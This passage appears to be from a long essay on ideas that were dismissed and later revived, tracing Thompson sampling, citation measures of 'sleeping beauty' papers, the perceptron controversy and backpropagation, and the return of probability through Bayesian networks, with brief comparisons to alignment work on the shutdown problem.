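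Statisticians and computer scientists later studied many such problems, which they call bandit problems after the slot machine, but for decades few of them worked on Thompson's rule. In 2011 Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li tried it on simulated data and data from online advertising and news recommendation, and found it highly competitive with the usual methods. In 2012 Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal proved that its regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time, grows only logarithmically with the number of trials. The same year, Emilie Kaufmann, Nathaniel Korda and Rémi Munos proved that when each outcome is either a success or a failure, the rule's regret grows as slowly as possible in the long run.

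Thompson sampling did not change between 1933 and 2011. Simulations and proofs changed its standing, and researchers could have run the simulations decades earlier because they need only a computer. But like Mendel's paper, it is an example chosen because it was eventually recognised.

### Spotting the sleepers early

We have to wait for sleeping beauties because they are hard to recognise early. Researchers have identified more than 5,000 of them in computer science, enough to train a classifier to pick them out soon after publication. The classifier found 45 per cent of them, and 73 per cent of the papers it picked were sleeping beauties. Its performance improved as the papers aged.

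The 73 per cent depends on how common sleeping beauties were among the test papers. If they made up half, the classifier must have wrongly picked about 17 per cent of the ordinary papers. In a million papers that included 1,000 sleeping beauties, it would then pick 450 of them along with about 166,000 ordinary papers. That would be little help to a funder choosing which neglected work to support.

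Researchers have studied novelty more than any other feature. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted a paper as novel if its references brought together journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first few years, but more likely to be in the top 1 per cent in the long run.

*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* reports a similar delay, and measures its size, using more than 34 million papers. For each discipline it maps a network of concepts, linking two concepts once a paper has dealt with both. Occasionally a new link completes a ring of concepts around an empty middle, and the paper that adds it counts as opening a gap. For example, earlier papers had connected DNA computation to a problem about paths through a network only through a chain of intermediate subjects. Leonard Adleman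 joined the two ends in 1994 by demonstrating that DNA molecules could solve the problem. A 1997 paper then closed the gap by linking DNA computing to one of the intermediate subjects.

Fewer than one paper in a hundred opens a gap. After adjusting for field, year, team size and number of references, such papers received 6.1 per cent fewer citations in their first five years than papers that linked no new concepts, but 31.4 per cent more over twenty years. They drew level at about eight years. For example, if an ordinary paper had 10 citations after five years and 40 after twenty, a gap-opening one would have about 9.4 and 53. These papers start slightly slowly but are not ignored, and Adleman's had 253 citations within five years. Someone judging by five-year citations would slightly underrate such work, which is a reason to give early counts less weight, but not to expect a revival of work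 that nobody cites.

*Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. Across its 41 million papers, novel papers attract attention immediately, and lasting influence belongs to disruptive papers, those that later researchers cite in place of earlier work. Part of the conflict comes from the word "novel". Li and colleagues apply it to papers whose references come from journals that are seldom cited together, which is a different test from opening a gap or making a first-ever combination. They also find that new methods displace established ideas more often than new theories do, which would be a bad sign for alignment formalisms if the measure of displacement were sound.

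That measure is the disruption index. It sorts later papers into those that cite the paper in question without its references (*a*), those that cite both (*b*), and those that cite only the references (*c*):

$$D=\frac{a-b}{a+b+c}$$

A paper scores close to 1 on the disruption index if later papers cite it without citing its references. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that a paper can score high without having much influence. For example, a paper scores 0.33 if two later papers cite it alone, one cites it along with its references, and none cites only its references. Larrègue and Gingras also recalculated the results of a 2026 paper in *Science* that used the index to link disruption with young researchers. Iraq and Nigeria scored highest, with more than 56 per cent of their papers counted as disruptive or close to it.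 The figure for China, whose researchers were about as early in their careers, was 26.9 per cent. They suggest that the index may partly reflect authors replacing international references with local ones.

If Larrègue and Gingras are right, the contrast between methods and theories has little support. The finding that gap-opening papers start slowly would still hold, because it rests on ordinary citation counts, though they would object to treating those counts as a measure of quality.

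### Do alignment formalisms fit?

Alignment formalisms partly resemble the mathematical sleepers. They come from a small group, and a much larger neighbouring field, AI engineering, could one day need them. The most extreme awakenings happen when another field takes up the work in this way. But physicists ignored Romans's theory, whereas specialists have argued over the shutdown problem.

Citation measures are also less reliable in a small field. Ten people who regularly cite one another can keep a paper above van Raan's limit of one citation a year, so it would never count as asleep even if nobody outside the group had heard of it.

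A forum post that revives a neglected work may leave no trace in the citation record. Nobody could repeat Ke's cross-field test on forum posts either, because the test infers a paper's subject from its journal and posts have no journal.

The citation histories are also too short to show whether the corrigibility report or Thornley's 2024 theorem on shutdown is a sleeper. The report was published in 2015, so a twenty-year count of its citations will not be complete until 2035. The theorem has not yet reached the five-year mark at which most studies of sleeping beauties begin.

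It is more useful to look at what the late successes lacked. Romans's theory needed D-branes, which more work on supergravity alone could not have produced. Zachary's data needed a field that had a use for a benchmark. Something similar may be happening to the shutdown problem, since experimenters now put language models in a version of its scenario without using its theorems. Thompson's rule needed someone to run it, and by Alex_Altair's account, agent foundations does not yet have a theory definite enough to run.

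## Neural networks, dismissed twice

AI researchers largely gave up on neural networks in the 1960s and again in the 1990s. Unlike most of the late successes described so far, which began in obscurity, neural networks were covered in newspapers from the start, and the people who turned against them knew them well. Their history is therefore a closer parallel to alignment formalisms, whose critics have mostly read the work. The case is famous because neural networks eventually succeeded, so it doesn't show how often dismissed ideas return. But the record is good enough to check what the critics knew at the time and whether they drew the right conclusion from it.

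### One layer of adjustable weights

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced the perceptron in 1957 as a model of how a brain might learn to recognise patterns. His machine, the Mark 1, had a grid of 400 light sensors. Each of its 512 association units took signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed connections. Each of its eight output units multiplied the signals from the association units by adjustable weights, added them up, and fired if the sum exceeded a threshold.

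Training worked by correcting mistakes. If an output unit did not fire when it should have, the procedure raised the weights on the active association units, and if it fired wrongly, the procedure lowered them. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of the weights sorts the patterns correctly, the procedure finds one after a finite number of corrections.

The theorem is no help with tasks for which no such setting exists. The smallest example is exclusive or, or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Take a single output unit with two inputs, weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and a threshold *θ*. To compute XOR it must satisfy four inequalities:

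1. With both inputs off, it stays silent: 0 ≤ *θ*.
2. With only the first input on, it fires: *w*₁ > *θ*.
3. With only the second input on, it fires: *w*₂ > *θ*.
4. With both inputs on, it stays silent: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

Adding inequalities 2 and 3 gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*, which contradicts inequality 4. No weights work, however long the unit is trained. A threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible functions of four.

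Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In Mikel Olazaran's example (*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, 1991), the added unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output unit. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and weights of 1 on the two inputs. Its total is 0 with no inputs on, 1 with either one on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 with both on, so it fires only when exactly one input is on, which is XOR.

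Researchers now call such an intermediate unit a hidden unit, and a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights a multilayer network. J. K. Hawkins described both the XOR problem and this remedy in a 1961 review, but nobody then had a reliable way to train a multilayer network. When the output is wrong, Rosenblatt's rule gives the direction in which to change the output unit's weights, but it doesn't specify what the hidden unit should have done.

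### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of MIT, published *Perceptrons* in 1969 after several years of work. They analysed machines with a single layer of adjustable weights, in which each association unit could compute any function of the sensors connected to it. A perceptron's order is the largest number of sensors connected to any one association unit. A unit connected to the whole image could compute the answer by itself, so Minsky and Papert asked what a perceptron could do when each unit was connected to only a small part.

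One of their results concerns parity, the question of whether the number of points switched on is odd or even. XOR is parity for two points. Suppose that an image has *n* points and each association unit is connected to at most *k* of them. The perceptron's total, averaged over all images with exactly *m* points on, is then a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. If the perceptron gets parity right, this average must cross the threshold each time *m* goes up by one, which makes *n* crossings between 0 and *n*. A polynomial of degree less than *n* cannot cross the threshold *n* times, so at least one unit must be connected to every point in the image.

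They also proved that the order needed to tell whether a figure is all in one piece grows without limit as the image gets larger. A related proof covers perceptrons whose association units each take input from only a small disc of the image. Three long horizontal bars, one above another, illustrate it. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece if one stroke goes up and the other goes down, and in two pieces if both go the same way. No disc covers both ends, so the perceptron's weighted sum is a contribution from the left end, plus one from the right, plus a constant. The perceptron must fire when the strokes differ and not when they match, which is XOR again, with the two ends as inputs.

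Ordinary computer programs can easily compute parity and connectedness, as Minsky and Papert pointed out. David Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see either property at a glance. This is a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it is little help to an engineer who needs a machine to solve these problems. Block also replied that nobody in the field regarded the single-layer machine as more than a first step.

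Minsky and Papert proved nothing about multilayer networks. In a short passage they reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", said that confirming or rejecting this was an important research problem, and allowed that someone might yet find a powerful convergence theorem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this judgement the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. It was a bad guess, but they labelled it as one, and many readers treated it as part of the mathematics.

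### Did the book kill the field?

In the usual story, Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* stopped research on perceptrons. Minsky encouraged this version in 1981, when he told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". Papert (1988), who admitted that he was not a neutral observer, complained that AI researchers had taken the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, when more than half of it described things that perceptrons could do. By then neural networks were popular again, and Papert had a reason to play down his part.

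Olazaran interviewed many of the participants in 1989, and by their accounts most of the departures came before the book. Two of the three main American groups had already left. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had invented the least mean squares algorithm, a rule for training a single layer. Widrow's group then spent years looking for a general rule for training several layers and, he said, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". In about 1965 he moved to adaptive antennas, where the same algorithm worked at once. Engineers later used it in modems and in devices that cancel echoes on telephone lines.

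The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money and ideas at about the same time. Nils Nilsson, one of its leaders, wrote in 1965 that no one knew an efficient way to train all the layers of a network together. The group turned to building a mobile robot, Shakey, using symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by rules. They hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them the programming language they needed.

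Only Rosenblatt was left to answer the book, and he was short of money. The Office of Naval Research, his main sponsor, made grants of around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, gave hundreds of thousands or millions to projects it favoured. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to raise more money long before the book came out. Federal spending on science had grown more slowly since about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget restricted its research to work with direct military relevance. A Cornell colleague blamed the amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants. When he died in a boating accident in 1971, Rosenblatt was still planning a perceptron that would see, hear and speak.

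Denicoff also said that, as a funder, he had often heard researchers insist that they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars. In his experience, a programme made 80 or 90 per cent of the progress it would ever make within its first few years. Nothing about Rosenblatt's request for patience would have distinguished it from requests that deserved refusal.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the power of a book about one layer to settle opinion about many to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then controlled the money and authority in the field. He is persuasive about how people read the book, but less so about why researchers left. He adopts a principle from the sociology of science that technical superiority is the result of a settled controversy and so cannot be its cause. That rules out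 from the start the possibility that the critics won because neural networks were stuck. His own interviews suggest that they were stuck. The veterans might have remembered their departures as more sensible than they were, but their accounts agree with Nilsson's book and with a list of fifteen unsolved problems that Rosenblatt published in 1962, which included training earlier layers and telling whether a figure is in one piece.

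*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, reports that the AI community as a whole grew steadily through the 1970s. Neural networks survived mainly outside that community, as models of the brain and of memory. Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson continued this work in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen, David Willshaw and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. European research was strong enough that the 1973 Lighthill report on British AI gave neural networks as much attention as symbolic AI.

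Of the four verdicts, multilayer networks received "intractable", meaning that people could state the problem but believed it had no practical solution. Three capable groups had failed for years, which was a good reason to move most of the funding elsewhere but poor evidence that no solution existed. The theorems of 1969 did not strengthen that evidence, because every expert already knew that one layer was not enough.

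### An algorithm that several people had already found

The missing method is backpropagation. It requires replacing the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, such as the logistic function, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. A small change in a weight usually leaves the output of a threshold unit unchanged, so it doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight. Once the curve is smooth, researchers can use the chain rule of calculus to work back from the output and calculate how much the error would change if any given weight moved slightly.

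The smallest case has one input *x*, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit's output *h* is the logistic function of *wx*, and the final output is *y* = *vh*. If the target is *t* and the error is *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)², then:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial v}=(y-t)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}=(y-t)\,v\,h(1-h)\,x$$

Suppose *x* = 1, *w* = 0, *v* = 2 and the target is 0. Then *h* = 0.5 and *y* = 1, which is too high by 1. Both slopes are 0.5, and the slope for *w* is calculated as 1 × 2 × 0.25 × 1. Lowering each weight by a tenth of its slope reduces the output to about 0.95, and repeating the step brings it closer to 0. The early groups lacked a measure of how much the hidden unit contributed to the mistake, which the product (*y* − *t*)*v* provides.

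In the backward pass, each layer reuses the products already computed for the layer after it. A single backward pass therefore gives the slope for every weight and takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once, as *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) notes. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each.

Control engineers understood backpropagation in the 1960s, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), which cites a textbook that Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho published in 1969, the same year as *Perceptrons*. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the first explicit, efficient version for arbitrary networks to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, though he did not mention neural networks there.

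Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, did make the connection. He told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and argued that real neurons vary their firing continuously, and that this gave a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. Minsky was not interested. When Olazaran asked him about funding, Minsky brought up Werbos unprompted, calling the idea trivial and saying that it typically needed 100,000 repetitions and tended to get stuck at a local optimum. Werbos's thesis committee also had doubts, and in his 1974 dissertation he adapted the method to forecasting. He applied it to neural networks in 1981. Few people appreciated his work until David Parker, who had also arrived at the method, came across it.

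By then the revival had begun from another direction. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network in which the connection between any two units has the same strength both ways. Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, explains that such a network recalls a memory by settling into one of its stored patterns, like a ball rolling downhill and coming to rest. Hopfield estimated that a network of *N* units could hold about 0.15*N* patterns. In 1985 Hinton and two colleagues built on this work with the Boltzmann machine, which could train hidden units, though slowly.

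In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation for multilayer networks. Hinton has since confirmed that many people invented it before them, and *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) attributes the success of the 1986 work to its use in psychology. In one demonstration, a network trained on facts about two family trees learned to represent each person's generation and nationality in its hidden units without being programmed to.

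Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and that paper, and about twenty between the first departures from the field and the return to it. Papert thought the demonstrations of the 1980s could easily have run on the computers of 1970, while Minsky thought those computers were perhaps too slow and expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *the perceptron controversy* agrees with Minsky about useful systems, because neural networks need far more silicon than ordinary programs. Both views can be right, since a demonstration of XOR takes very little computing and a system that recognises photographs takes a great deal. Limited computing power would have delayed the applications, but the research had stopped for lack of an algorithm. The algorithm's ingredients were in print by 1970, and an expert who questioned the all-or-nothing unit could have put them together, as Werbos did.

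### The second decline

Backpropagation spread quickly in the late 1980s, but the machine-learning community lost interest within about a decade. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics*, Hinton blamed the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the boundary with the widest possible margin on either side. Support vector machines did better at recognising handwritten digits, which had been backpropagation's showpiece. Hinton said that psychologists kept using backpropagation.

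Support vector machines beat neural networks only narrowly and briefly on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that a neural network trained on artificially distorted examples got 0.8 per cent wrong. Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf cut the error rate to 0.56 per cent with support vector machines in 2002, a difference of 24 digits. A year later, a group at Microsoft reached 0.4 per cent with a neural network.

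Researchers had better reasons than the digit scores to doubt neural networks. Training a support vector machine always leads to a single best solution, whereas a neural network can settle on a poor one. In deep networks, which have many layers, the error signal can also fade on its way back to the early layers, a problem Sepp Hochreiter analysed in 1991. The slope of the logistic curve is never more than 0.25, its value in the example above. Over ten layers, those slopes alone shrink the error signal to less than a millionth of its size, so the early layers learn almost nothing unless large weights make up the loss. Papert had warned in 1988 that the whole revival rested on toy-sized problems, and that no theory showed the networks would still work on large ones.

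The verdict was again "intractable", this time about training deep networks in practice, and a good alternative made it easier to accept. It was sound advice on which method to use for a few thousand examples on a 1998 computer, but not a sound forecast, because neither the critics nor the defenders had evidence about networks a thousand times larger. It was too sweeping even at the time, since LeCun's networks were reading more than a tenth of all the cheques in the United States by the end of the 1990s.

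A few small groups kept going. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, which preserves the error signal over long sequences. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research paid for a modest programme under Hinton that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed that they could train a deep network by pre-training it one layer at a time. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, found that pre-training was unnecessary. They got the error on the digits down to 0.35 per cent using plain backpropagation, many distorted copies of the training images and a fast graphics processor.

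The result that changed most minds came in 2012, in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants had 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and an entry failed on a test image if the right label was not among its five guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered deep neural networks and had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The next best entry had 26.2 per cent, about the same as the previous year's winner. Part of the lead came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on extra images, but a single network without those images had 18.2 per cent and would still have won easily.

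Each of these networks had about 60 million weights and took five or six days to train on two graphics processors made for video games. The training algorithm was still backpropagation. Krizhevsky and colleagues had replaced the logistic curve with a function whose slope is 1 whenever the unit is active, so the error signal faded less, and had used a newer technique to stop the network from memorising its examples. These changes helped, but the larger differences from the 1990s were in data and computing power. The dismissal had lasted about seventeen years, counting from the mid-1990s, and no argument available in 1998 could have ended it sooner.

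### What came back

Minsky and Papert guessed wrong about multilayer networks, from which the networks that won in 2012 descend, but their theorems still hold. A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, and no one has revived the single-layer perceptron as a general model of vision. No one has found the general convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert thought might rescue multilayer networks, either. Researchers came to trust backpropagation because it worked, although it is not guaranteed to find good weights. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that gradient-based methods like it fail to learn the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs once there are more than a few dozen inputs.

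In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The single-layer machine could do none of this, and the critics of the 1960s were right to say that it never would.

Block's 1970 defence of the perceptron as only a first step was therefore right about the line of research, but it did not vindicate the perceptron itself. A defender of the shutdown problem could be right in the same limited way. A later theory might show how to build agents that accept correction without the utility functions and the button, and the verdict on the 2015 model would still stand.

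## Probability and graphical models in AI

Neural networks returned to favor when researchers had a training algorithm, more data and faster computers. AI researchers also rejected probability theory for a time, but it returned mainly because they found a better way to write down the mathematics. The critics understood probability and gave specific reasons why a machine could not rely on it, and other researchers answered them with mathematics. This makes the episode the closest historical match to a dispute over an alignment formalism.

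### Too many numbers

In 1969 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and Patrick Hayes described a plan for a machine that would store general knowledge as logical sentences and deduce from them what to do. They agreed that the machine would eventually have to represent the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence. They thought it was unclear how to do this for sentences about "all" or "some" things in a way that matched how strongly people believe them. They also argued that people don't ordinarily have the information needed to assign the numbers, so a formalism that required numerical probabilities could not express what people do know.

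Suppose a doctor wants to reason about *n* yes-or-no variables, such as whether a patient has a fever. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of answers. There are 2ⁿ combinations, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the doctor has to find 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. Five variables need 31 numbers, twenty need 1,048,575, and a hundred need more than 10³⁰. McCarthy and Hayes did not make this calculation in their objection, but it was behind much of the later opposition to probability.

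If you look up someone's number and dial it, you will reach them unless the page is torn, the line is down, or something else has gone wrong, and nobody can list every exception. As a tentative alternative, McCarthy and Hayes proposed writing only that dialling "normally" leads to a conversation, and letting the machine conclude that it "probably" will unless it knows of a reason why not. They warned that these ideas might prove useless.

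The judgment against probability became stricter as it spread. When David Heckerman came to Stanford in the early 1980s to study medicine and AI, his teachers told him that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty. In *Heckerthoughts*, a memoir of the period, Heckerman (2023) recalls that this surprised him after six years of physics, where everyone used it.

### Certainty factors

A well-known way to cut the count was to assume that a patient's symptoms are independent once the disease is known, so that learning about one symptom does not change the chance of another. For one disease and four symptoms, this takes nine numbers instead of 31. The assumption is often false, because two signs of the same inflammation tend to appear together, and researchers called the method "idiot Bayes".

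In the mid-1970s Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan designed certainty factors to avoid that assumption. They used them in MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies a specialist's rules) for diagnosing meningitis and blood infections. Each rule has the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis", with a number between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence should raise (if positive) or lower (if negative) belief in the hypothesis.

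Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains how certainty factors work with a story. Mr Holmes is at work when his neighbour Watson, a practical joker, calls to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, then calls to say the same. Watson's call supports "the alarm is ringing" with a factor of 0.5, and hers with 0.9. The program combines two positive factors by adding them and subtracting their product, which gives 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Another rule links the alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99. The program multiplies factors along a chain of rules, and 0.95 × 0.99 is about 0.94. The method needs only one number for each rule, and a programmer can add a rule without checking the others.

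Early in 1985, while listening to Shortliffe teach the model, Heckerman suspected that certainty factors were probabilities in disguise. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on a hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. For a ratio *λ* of at least 1, Heckerman set

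$$CF=\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}$$

Watson's factor of 0.5 then corresponds to a ratio of 2, and Mrs Gibbons's factor of 0.9 to a ratio of 10. Their product is 20, which converts back to a factor of 0.95, the same number MYCIN's rule gives.

This match revealed the assumptions behind certainty factors. Multiplying two likelihood ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that the rules must also form a tree, and emphasised that practical applications rarely meet these conditions. A critic had already shown in 1976, a year after certainty factors appeared in print, that much of the model follows from probability theory plus an assumption of independence.

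Suppose, for example, that radio, television and newspaper reports of a disaster each support "thousands have died" with a certainty factor of 0.5. Together they give 0.875, but if all three reporters relied on the same telephone interview, the right figure is still about 0.5. The program treats both cases the same way. When there are more than two possible hypotheses, the independence conditions are practically impossible to meet, even where those of idiot Bayes hold. Shortliffe and Buchanan had therefore replaced an unrealistic assumption with a stronger and less obvious one.

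Holmes's alarm shows another way that if-then rules fail. Suppose an earthquake can set off the alarm, and Holmes hears on the radio that there has been one. He should become more confident that the alarm is ringing and less confident that there is a burglar, because the earthquake explains the noise. But the rule "if alarm, then burglary" raises belief in a burglary whenever belief in the alarm rises, whatever the reason, so the news of an earthquake makes a burglary seem more likely. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries does not help, since the program would apply it even if nobody had called. To get every case right, the programmer would need a rule for each combination of observations, and the problem of exponential growth returns.

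### Ten numbers instead of thirty-one

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a middle way between using the full table and assuming independence throughout. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, noted that people hesitate to judge the probability of many things happening together, but can easily tell whether one thing directly influences another. He proposed recording these judgements in a diagram, now called a Bayesian network. Each variable is a node, with arrows running to it from the variables that directly influence it, called its parents. No path of arrows leads back to its starting point. The builder then gives the probability of each variable for each combination of its parents' values. Models that use a graph to show which variables depend directly on which are called graphical models.

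The mathematics starts from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any joint distribution. With the variables listed in some order, the joint probability is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Five yes-or-no variables still need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 numbers in this form. Fewer are needed when each factor leaves out the earlier variables that make no difference once the variable's parents are known.

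In Holmes's case, take the variables in the order burglary (*b*), earthquake (*e*), alarm (*a*), Watson's call (*w*) and Mrs Gibbons's call (*g*). Burglaries and earthquakes do not influence each other. The alarm depends on both. Each neighbour reacts only to the alarm, so once Holmes knows whether it rang, a burglary tells him nothing more about whether they will call. The joint distribution is then

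$$P(b,e,a,w,g)=P(b)\,P(e)\,P(a\mid b,e)\,P(w\mid a)\,P(g\mid a)$$

The factors need 1, 1, 4, 2 and 2 numbers, ten in total. The advantage grows quickly with the number of variables. For a hundred binary variables with at most three parents each, the factors need at most 800 numbers, while the full table needs more than 10³⁰.

Heckerman supplies the ten numbers. The chance of a burglary is 1 in 10,000 and that of an earthquake 3 in 10,000. The alarm rings with probability 0.95 after a burglary, 0.2 after an earthquake, 0.96 after both and 0.01 after neither. Watson calls with probability 0.8 if the alarm is ringing and 0.4 if it is not, and Mrs Gibbons with 0.4 and 0.04. Working through the formula gives these results:

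| What Holmes knows | Chance that the alarm rang | Chance of a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Both neighbours called | 17% | 0.16% |
| Both called, and there was an earthquake | 83% | 0.04% |

News of the earthquake makes the alarm far more likely and the burglary less likely, without anyone having to write a rule about earthquakes and burglars.

The arrows also run from disease to symptom, the reverse of MYCIN's rules. This is more convenient because experts find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom. That figure is more stable too, because the chance that a patient with the symptom has the disease rises when the disease becomes more common. In an interview on the website Edge, Pearl explained that the builder describes only the subject, such as a disease and its symptoms, and the computer revises the probabilities when evidence arrives.

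The saving depends on the order of the variables. Pearl's example is a set of coins and a detector that lights up if any coin lands heads. If the coins come first, each needs only a single arrow, to the detector, but if the detector comes first, every variable depends on every earlier one and nothing is saved. Pearl thought that people usually avoid such orderings because they put causes before effects. A variable with many parents also needs a large table, since the table doubles in size with each parent, unless the parents act in some simple way, such as each being able to cause the effect on its own.

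### Belief propagation and its limits

Even when the distribution is stored compactly, finding the probability of a burglary by adding up every combination of the other variables takes exponentially many steps. Pearl's method, belief propagation, avoids this when the network is a tree, in which every variable except the root has exactly one parent.

His example is a murder with three suspects. Variable *A* is the killer, and *B* is the last person to hold the weapon. The killer was the last holder with probability 0.8, and each of the other two suspects was the last holder with probability 0.1. The evidence so far gives the suspects probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of being the killer. Node *A* sends these numbers down to *B*, which multiplies them by the link probabilities and gets 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17 for the last holder.

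A laboratory then examines the fingerprints and scores how well they fit each suspect, giving 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Node *B* multiplies its numbers by these scores and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.74, 0.14 and 0.12. It also averages the scores, using the link probabilities as weights, and sends the results (0.75, 0.61 and 0.54) up to *A* as a message. Node *A* multiplies these by its earlier numbers and rescales, which raises the probability that the first suspect is the killer from 0.80 to 0.84.

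Such a scheme has to avoid circular reasoning. When a program raises its belief in a fire, it should also raise its belief in smoke, but if it then counted that as new evidence of fire, its confidence would grow without reason. Pearl prevented this by keeping support from above a node separate from support from below it. Each message a node sends to a neighbour leaves out what that neighbour contributed. Each piece of evidence therefore passes through the tree only once, and if all the nodes work at the same time, the calculation takes time proportional to the longest path in the tree.

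The method extends to networks like Holmes's, in which a variable may have several parents but there is at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. It breaks down when there are loops. If burglars took advantage of earthquakes, for example, an arrow from earthquake to burglary would create a second route from earthquake to alarm. Messages might then circulate indefinitely without reaching a correct answer. Pearl suggested merging variables into a single larger one, but this soon requires huge tables. He also suggested assuming a value for a variable to cut the loop and repeating the calculation for each value, which can take exponentially long if there are many loops.

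Later results showed that no method can be efficient for every network unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Grove and Pearl (2014) note that exact calculation in general networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast method, and that approximation is hard too. The complaint that probability was computationally intractable was therefore true in general, but Bayesian networks succeeded because many practical problems have few loops, or loops that a good approximation can handle.

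### The argument of the 1980s

Pearl and Peter Cheeseman of SRI International started an open argument about probability at the American AI conference in 1984. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) dismissed certainty factors, fuzzy logic and several other rivals to probability as unnecessary. He traced most objections to the idea that a probability is a frequency, the share of past cases in which something happened. On that view, a doctor who has never seen a particular combination of symptoms cannot assign a probability to a diagnosis. Cheeseman instead defined probability as a measure of belief given the evidence, which a doctor can have without having seen an identical case.

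He applied this to a puzzle that Shortliffe and Buchanan had used to justify certainty factors. An expert says that three observations support a streptococcus infection to degree 0.7, but is unwilling to say that they support its absence to degree 0.3. Cheeseman answered that the puzzle omits the probability of infection before the observations. If that was 0.01, the observations raise it to 0.7 and lower the probability of no infection from 0.99 to 0.3, so they support only the infection.

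Cheeseman's answer to missing information was weaker than Pearl's. He proposed filling the gaps with the most even distribution consistent with what is known, which in its simplest form means assuming independence wherever nobody has reported a connection. His method can give a probability for every case, but it did not show how to organise a large body of knowledge or calculate with it quickly.

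A theoretical argument for probability had been available for decades. The physicist Richard Cox had shown that, with some assumptions about smoothness, degrees of belief that meet a few simple demands must obey the ordinary laws of probability, apart from a possible change of scale. Belief in a proposition must be a single number. Belief in "*x* and *y*" must depend only on belief in *y* and on belief in *x* given *y*. Belief that *x* is false must depend only on belief that *x* is true. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, reintroduced the proof to AI researchers and said that it had remained obscure. According to Heckerman, the whole argument was known by 1955. Defenders of rival methods now had to say which demand they rejected, but McCarthy and Hayes could have accepted the argument and still asked where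 the numbers would come from.

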